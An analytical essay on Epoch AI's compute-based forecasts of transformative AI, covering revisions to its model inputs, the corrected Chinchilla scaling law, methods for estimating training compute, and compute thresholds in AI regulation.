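With the inputs of May 2023, the median year for transformative AI was 2036. By January 2024 it was 2033, with a 10% chance by 2025, as Henshall reported in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (2024), an article for TIME. The website now gives a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Epoch kept a log of its changes, and the direction in which each should have pushed the date is fairly clear:

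| Date | Change | Likely effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | Algorithmic progress: 0.35–0.75 orders of magnitude a year, from a staff poll, gives way to 0.21–0.65, from computer vision | Later |
| 31 July 2023 | Lower requirement, because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound | Earlier |
| 23 August 2023 | Fix for a bug that made the requirement extremely low in a few simulations | Slightly later |
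| 20 October 2023 | Spending growth rises from 34–91% a year to 146–246%, algorithmic progress to 0.244–0.775 | Earlier |
| 9 January 2024 | Figures no longer assume that transformative AI arrives by 2100 | Later |

Epoch did not publish the output after each step, so the log doesn't show how much each change contributed. The October revision looks large enough to have had the most effect, but Henshall still quoted the median of 2033 in January 2024, and Convergence Analysis quoted it that May. The only log entry after October, dated 5 March 2024, records that Epoch switched off the interactive controls. No logged change of inputs therefore explains the drop from 2033 to 2029. One guess is that the October inputs reached the displayed figures only when Epoch rebuilt the website.

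Epoch's description of the model also contains three conflicting intervals for spending growth. It gives historical growth as 25.9% to 151.3% a year and assumed future growth as 146% to 246%, while the technical appendix still samples from the old 34% to 91%. The first two make more sense as orders of magnitude, where they come to 0.1–0.4 and about 0.39–0.54 a year. In October Epoch switched from the trend for the very largest runs to the trend for all significant runs, and the historical interval is probably left over from before the switch. The appendix isn't a reliable guide to what the simulations did, because its formula for chip specialization takes the larger of two values where a cap needs the smaller.

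These differences greatly affect the date. Spending takes sixteen years to grow from $61 million to the median cap of $165 billion at the midpoint of the old interval (about 63% a year), but seven years at the midpoint of the new one.

### The same model with forecasters' inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute and the researcher Rose Hadshar tested how far the result depends on extrapolating recent trends. In 2022 the institute had run a four-month tournament on existential risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about a third of whom worked on neither AI nor existential risk. Hadshar and the institute put the tournament's forecasts of training costs and algorithmic efficiency into the first version of Epoch's model. They left everything else unchanged, including the compute requirement, which no tournament question covered.

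| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Slower growth in spending made the most difference, followed closely by slower algorithmic progress. The starting cost hardly mattered. Some forecasters had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, and others that nobody could sustain the 44-fold efficiency gain that image classifiers had made in seven years. The forecasters finished in October 2022, before Epoch published the studies behind its own inputs. Even so, if Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is right, the superforecasters' figure for the largest training run was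 already too low when they gave it. The expert column is based on answers from only 14 to 19 people.

A median of 2052 or 2065 is still far earlier than the superforecasters and experts expected. Asked directly, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, and the experts gave it 16%. Part of the gap comes from the definition. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak within a year, and training a capable model does not guarantee that. But the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 and the experts 25%, so most of them evidently did not accept the model's assumptions. The experts' answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since they put the chance of such growth at 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100.

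### Changing the judge and the scaling law

Convergence Analysis varied the two inputs that came from polls of Epoch's staff and kept the growth rates fixed. The first input is the slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge. Epoch's 80% interval for it runs from 6.6 to 433. Narrowing the interval to 5–100 moved the median date from 2033 to 2039, and an interval of 2–5, for judges who are nearly ideal, moved it to 2076. The second input is the length of text over which the model must pass for a person. Making it ten times longer, about ten papers instead of one, gave a median of 2057.

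Under the original scaling law, making the text ten times longer raises the compute requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude, or 4.6 after Epoch's scaling. The model probably takes 24 years to meet that increase because spending has reached its cap in many simulations by then, so further gains can come only from hardware and algorithms. Changes in the other direction had much less effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, since the update on past runs makes requirements below 10^25 FLOP unlikely.

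The scaling law itself turned out to contain an error. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit that Hoffmann's group at DeepMind had published. They did not have the original data, so they took a chart from the paper, read each training run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and worked out the loss from the dot's color. This gave them 245 runs, of which they set aside five outliers. Their best fit was

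$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The exponent on the amount of training data, *D*, is much higher than the original 0.28, partly because of rounding. The source files of the DeepMind paper give 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical 100 billion tokens. The other cause was that the DeepMind group mistakenly averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped before it found the best fit. One of the group's lead authors confirmed this mistake.

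The same fault explains why the original paper gave such a narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent describing how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had done fewer than 500. The faulty fit also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20. The corrected fit gives about 20, which agrees with the original paper's two other methods.

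Later work supports the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered the data and found an interval more than forty times wider than DeepMind's. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's practical advice to increase model size and data together holds up well.

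The correction means that loss falls faster with compute in the Direct Approach. With the median slowdown factor, the compute needed to pass for a person drops from about 10^31 to about 10^29 FLOP over one 5,600-token paper, and from about 10^35 to between 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP over the median threshold of 21,000 tokens. Convergence Analysis put both versions of the law into a Python notebook that Epoch had released. There, the correction moved the median year from 2054 to 2044, raised the chance by 2050 from 43% to 62%, and cut the median compute requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. The notebook's assumptions differ from those of the interactive model, so the ten-year shift is more informative than either date. Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch intended to add the corrected law to the interactive model. The inputs on Epoch's website are still DeepMind's.

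### The inputs against the record

Spending has grown much faster than the tournament's forecasters expected, and faster than Epoch's first version assumed. Epoch AI later found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. *Trends in AI*, a set of Epoch AI charts updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. The May 2023 interval was equivalent to growth of 1.3- to 1.9-fold a year and the October interval to 2.5- to 3.5-fold, so the revision was right, and recent growth is at the top of the revised range. The later medians of 2052 and 2065 therefore depend on spending forecasts that have already proved too low.

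The spending cap is harder to judge. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year. That covers everything the company runs, whereas the median cap of $165 billion applies to one training run. Chip supply may slow growth before a spending limit does. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand their compute faster than the world as a whole because others held most of the chips. Once the top labs hold a much larger share, their growth will depend on total chip production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

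Algorithmic progress also seems to have been faster than the model's default of 2.5-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models, then used three generations of Meta's Llama models to see how much the score rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to better algorithms.

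The sixfold estimate is shaky. Two of the Llama generations imply four- to fivefold progress, and the third implies twentyfold for reasons Ho and colleagues could not identify. Their full range is 1- to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16- to 60-fold progress for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, including levels that other models had reached long before, so it probably overstates progress at the frontier.

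The range is too wide to show whether AI is ahead of the model's schedule. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If progress had been sixfold a year for the three years since 2023, that run would count as about 10^29 effective FLOP, roughly the corrected requirement for one paper. It would count as 5 × 10^26 with no progress and 6 × 10^31 with fiftyfold progress a year.

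### What the model's authors expected

Epoch presented the model's figures as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its staff's overall view. Tamay Besiroglu told Henshall that researchers at Epoch tended to expect slower progress.

Barnett gave his own forecast in May 2023 in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. His median was 2045, with an 18% chance before 2030, a figure he had raised after criticism. The single most likely year was 2029. The late median came mostly from things the model leaves out, such as regulation, war, weak progress in robotics and the chance that the model itself is wrong, rather than from a high compute requirement, which he centered on about 10^32 FLOP, give or take three orders of magnitude. His forecast also required visible effects, a higher bar than having enough compute for training. World output or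 energy use had to rise 30% above its previous peak, or the human population had to fall below a billion.

Barnett almost entirely ruled out transformative AI within four years. He estimated that all the world's AI chips in 2023 could run at most about 10 million human-level workers, even if the right software already existed. But he called the interactive model conservative for two reasons. The Direct Approach gives an upper bound, and Epoch had not yet adjusted for this. The model also assumes past growth rates continue, although AI that enlarges the economy could speed all of them up. In a model by Tom Davidson, full automation comes around 2040 with this feedback and in 2053 without it.

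Epoch's more recent forecasts extrapolate from measured ability. Ho and colleagues projected their capability score in a straight line to October 2028, when the projected score corresponds to AI completing tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the projection naive because a slowdown in compute could slow progress and AI's contribution to research could speed it up. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

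## April to December 2023: the public database, its charts and their use by governments

The growth rates in the interactive model came from a database that Epoch's founders had started as volunteers. By the end of 2023 it covered over 800 machine learning systems. That year Epoch AI added hundreds of models, attached benchmark scores and rechecked older entries. Entries include the developer, publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and training compute. Developers seldom publish the training compute, so Epoch usually estimates it.

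### Counting operations and counting chips

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* explains that Epoch's first two methods follow a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. One method counts the arithmetic operations used in training. To process a token, a network multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

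OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens in training:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The rule is less accurate for small models. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, describes a model with 213 million parameters and a training run of 7.5 billion tokens, for which the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI gets 7.0 × 10^18 in *Estimation*, the database's guide to its methods, by adding up the layers one at a time. Most of the difference comes from about 60 million parameters in lookup tables that turn words into numbers and need almost no arithmetic. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch counts only those parameters.

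The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Epoch assumed that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers and that utilization was 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. In 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming a utilization of 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, and Epoch now gives a typical range of 30–50%. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because that avoids guessing the utilization.

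Epoch later added a benchmark-based method for estimating the compute used by models whose developers disclose almost nothing. It fits a curve of test scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to infer another model's compute from its scores. This assumes that the model's developer used compute about as efficiently as the developers of the models on the curve. If it was more efficient, the estimate is too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency.

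### GPT-4 and the case for disclosure

Epoch now labels each entry by how uncertain its estimate of training compute is. Nine times out of ten, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is labeled speculative because Epoch had only secondhand reports of the chips and the training time. In early 2023 Epoch estimated that training GPT-4 took up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 31 in each direction gives a range from about 10^24 FLOP, less than Google used for PaLM, to almost 10^27, more than the largest training run Epoch knows of today.

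In *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, Epoch complained that none of the award-winning papers at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously. Researchers need this figure to reproduce an experiment and to tell whether a better result came from a better method or just more compute. With enough such figures, forecasters could also relate compute to performance and predict what larger models would do.

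The piece also calls compute "a legible lever for external and internal regulation". A developer can calculate the compute of a training run in advance, when the model's capabilities and risks are still hard to judge. Epoch suggested special review for models above some compute threshold but did not propose a number. The United States adopted such a threshold several months later.

Besides secrecy, unreliable measurement was an obstacle. Epoch's staff had found that profilers, which measure what a program does as it runs, sometimes counted too many operations or too few. They asked the makers of common machine learning software to build in a reliable counter. In the meantime, they wanted developers to publish the total FLOP for the final training run, since the chip type and hours alone were "not an acceptable substitute".

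A common objection is that one FLOP is not always equivalent to another. In a comment on *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026), Kevin Lacker argued that companies would count differently and that an operation on an older chip isn't equivalent to one on a newer system. The 2023 piece had partly addressed this by recommending that developers also report the number format. But Epoch's database doesn't adjust for number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

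### The trends dashboard

On 11 April 2023 Epoch put its main statistics on compute, costs, data and hardware on one web page, *Machine Learning Trends* (2023). By Epoch's figures at the time, training compute had doubled every 20 months before the deep learning era and about every six months since, which is fourfold growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a similar rate of four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

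The cost figures came from Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. Using 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, Cottier estimated that the computing cost of the final training run had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.1-fold. The low end of the 90% interval was 0.37, or about 2.3-fold. The current rate of 3.5-fold is somewhat faster than Cottier's central estimate. The dollar amounts for single models are less reliable than the trend, because a company that designs its own chips, as Google does, pays a very different price from a customer who rents them.

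*Trends in Machine Learning Hardware*, published later in 2023, found that the speed of graphics chips in FLOP per second had doubled every 2.3 years, or grown about 35% a year. FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for chips made for machine learning, and energy efficiency doubled about every three years. The 16-bit speeds of Nvidia's chips fit the 2.3-year doubling time almost exactly, rising from 125 trillion operations per second on the V100 (2017) to 312 trillion on the A100 (2020).

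Together, the two studies explain most of the growth in compute. Spending rises 3.1-fold a year and chips deliver about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, so the amount of compute bought grows about 4.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for over three quarters of that growth. The 4.3-fold figure agrees with the measured trend, but this isn't independent confirmation, since any estimate of a training run's cost has to start from how much compute it used.

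The doubling time for chip speed leaves out a large one-time gain from specialized hardware that works with shorter numbers. Such hardware was already about ten times faster than the traditional 32-bit format, and chipmakers have increased this gain further. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, while older chips were only twice as fast. The rate of chip improvement in 2026 therefore depends a good deal on which format is measured.

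Chips' memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only about every four years, much more slowly than their speed. Epoch AI later looked for a trend in utilization among leading models and found, if anything, weak evidence of a rise, though the data were poor. One would have expected utilization to fall, because chips would spend more time waiting for data.

### Our World in Data's charts

Many readers saw Epoch's data through Our World in Data, an Oxford-based website that publishes charts on long-run global trends. Its founder, Max Roser, used the database for a large chart in the site's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), four months before Epoch's own dashboard appeared. Each circle on the chart represents an AI system, placed by its date and training compute, from a robotic mouse of 1950 to PaLM. His colleague Charlie Giattino kept an interactive version up to date, with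 companion charts for parameter counts and training data size. Other charts showed compute against parameters by field or type of institution, or the number of systems built by each sector.

Our World in Data's charts simplified the data. *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* divided every figure by 10^15 to give petaFLOP, so PaLM appeared as 2.5 billion petaFLOP. This made the axis easier to read but harder to compare with the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 billion petaFLOP. *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* merged all collaborations between companies and universities into one category, whichever side led, and grouped governments, nonprofits and research collectives under "Other".

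Epoch's charts cover systems it considers "notable". In 2024 a system could qualify through citations, historical significance, a marked advance or real-world use, and Epoch also used subjective judgment for systems since 2020. It now admits any model that cost over $1 million to train or has over a million monthly users. The charts therefore lean towards large and famous models, which makes them useful for studying the frontier but a poor guide to AI research as a whole.

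Anyone may reuse the charts for free. Epoch AI says its work was mentioned in 2023 by TIME, *The Economist*, *MIT Technology Review* and the *New York Times*, in Google's announcement of its chatbot Bard and on Nvidia's blog. It also began collaborating with Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, whose 2024 edition included training-cost estimates made with Epoch.

The current version, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, measures compute in FLOP again and uses color to show whether each model's developer reported the figure or Epoch estimated it. The database behind it covers over 3,700 models, more than four times as many as in 2023. According to Ritchie, half the notable models have no compute estimate. Almost none of the past year's leading models has one, and no developer of a leading model has reported its compute directly.

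In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (December 2026) called on AI companies to publish the figures, much as Epoch had in 2023. They argued that the public needs these figures to tell how much progress comes from compute and how much from know-how. Growth in compute may slow because chip factories and power plants take years to build, but better methods face no such limit.

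### Citations, consultations and "direct impact"

Epoch AI's 2023 Impact Report opens with the claim that Epoch "had a direct impact on government policies", but the details later in the report are more modest. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology discussed Epoch's work in *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, a paper published in October 2023 ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. This shows that officials found the data useful as background.

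Epoch also advised the department and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, through "consultations and collaborations". This is closer to influence, because officials chose to ask. Epoch submitted written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, but anyone can submit such evidence. Epoch did not name a policy that changed as a result in any of these cases. On this evidence, it informed governments in 2023, but "direct impact" overstates its role.

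### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or order imposes duties on a developer. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins or DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because of fears that such models could help someone design a pathogen.

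Epoch then checked the order against its database and found one protein language model above the biological threshold, xTrimoPGLM. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP under the counting rule. Epoch also pointed out that the order was unclear about models trained on mixed data and about general models fine-tuned (trained a little further) on biology. If the original training counted, even GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have exceeded the threshold after a little fine-tuning on proteins.

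This analysis came after the order, so it can't have shaped the number. The timing doesn't rule out influence on the EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, because Epoch had been advising the Joint Research Centre that year. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is just under Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed the real figure, so anyone who wanted to know which models would exceed the threshold had to use an outside estimate like Epoch's. Some indirect influence is plausible, but Epoch did not claim to have supplied the number.

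Epoch's data could show roughly who a compute threshold covered. Even this was hard for GPT-4, the most important model of the year, because the estimated range for its training compute includes both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 |
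| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |

Epoch has since become more closely involved in Europe. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) with three others for the Joint Research Centre. It belongs to a collection of outside studies on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office enforces. The study came out after the Act had set its compute threshold, and it carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. But the Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, so such advice could still affect it. Epoch has also released a tool that projects how many models will exceed any given threshold.

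### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used for its Claude models have typically been too high. Most of the models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

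In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the business professor Ethan Mollick, who had written about Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Mollick said Anthropic then contacted him and told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Number formats account for some of the error. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit numbers, using the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. After the announcement he lowered this to 25,000 chips working in 16-bit numbers. With half as many chips, each running at half the speed in 16-bit, his estimate falls about fourfold, to roughly 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Estimates inferred from a model's abilities will also be too high if the developer gets unusually much out of each FLOP, as Anthropic believes it does.

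Anthropic gave an upper bound for most models but no figure for any individual model, so outsiders can't use it to check Epoch's entries. A fourfold error would be well within the range Epoch allows for a speculative estimate. The direction of the errors is more worrying than their size, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out in a trend. If the newest models used less compute than people thought, forecasters have credited too much of recent progress to compute and too little to algorithms. Kaplan similarly concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, although he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for research.

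It also weakens the case for high thresholds. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25, though it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

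According to backslashN, the news was bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and its largest ones, such as Fable, may have used more compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

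The labs have begun to discuss a different measure, a model's loss after its first stage of training, on text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this loss for his company's models and suggested that labs agree not to go below certain levels until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's curve and pointed out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Loss would also be harder for outside researchers to check than compute, which they can estimate from chips and training time. They have no comparable way to estimate a loss that the developer keeps private.
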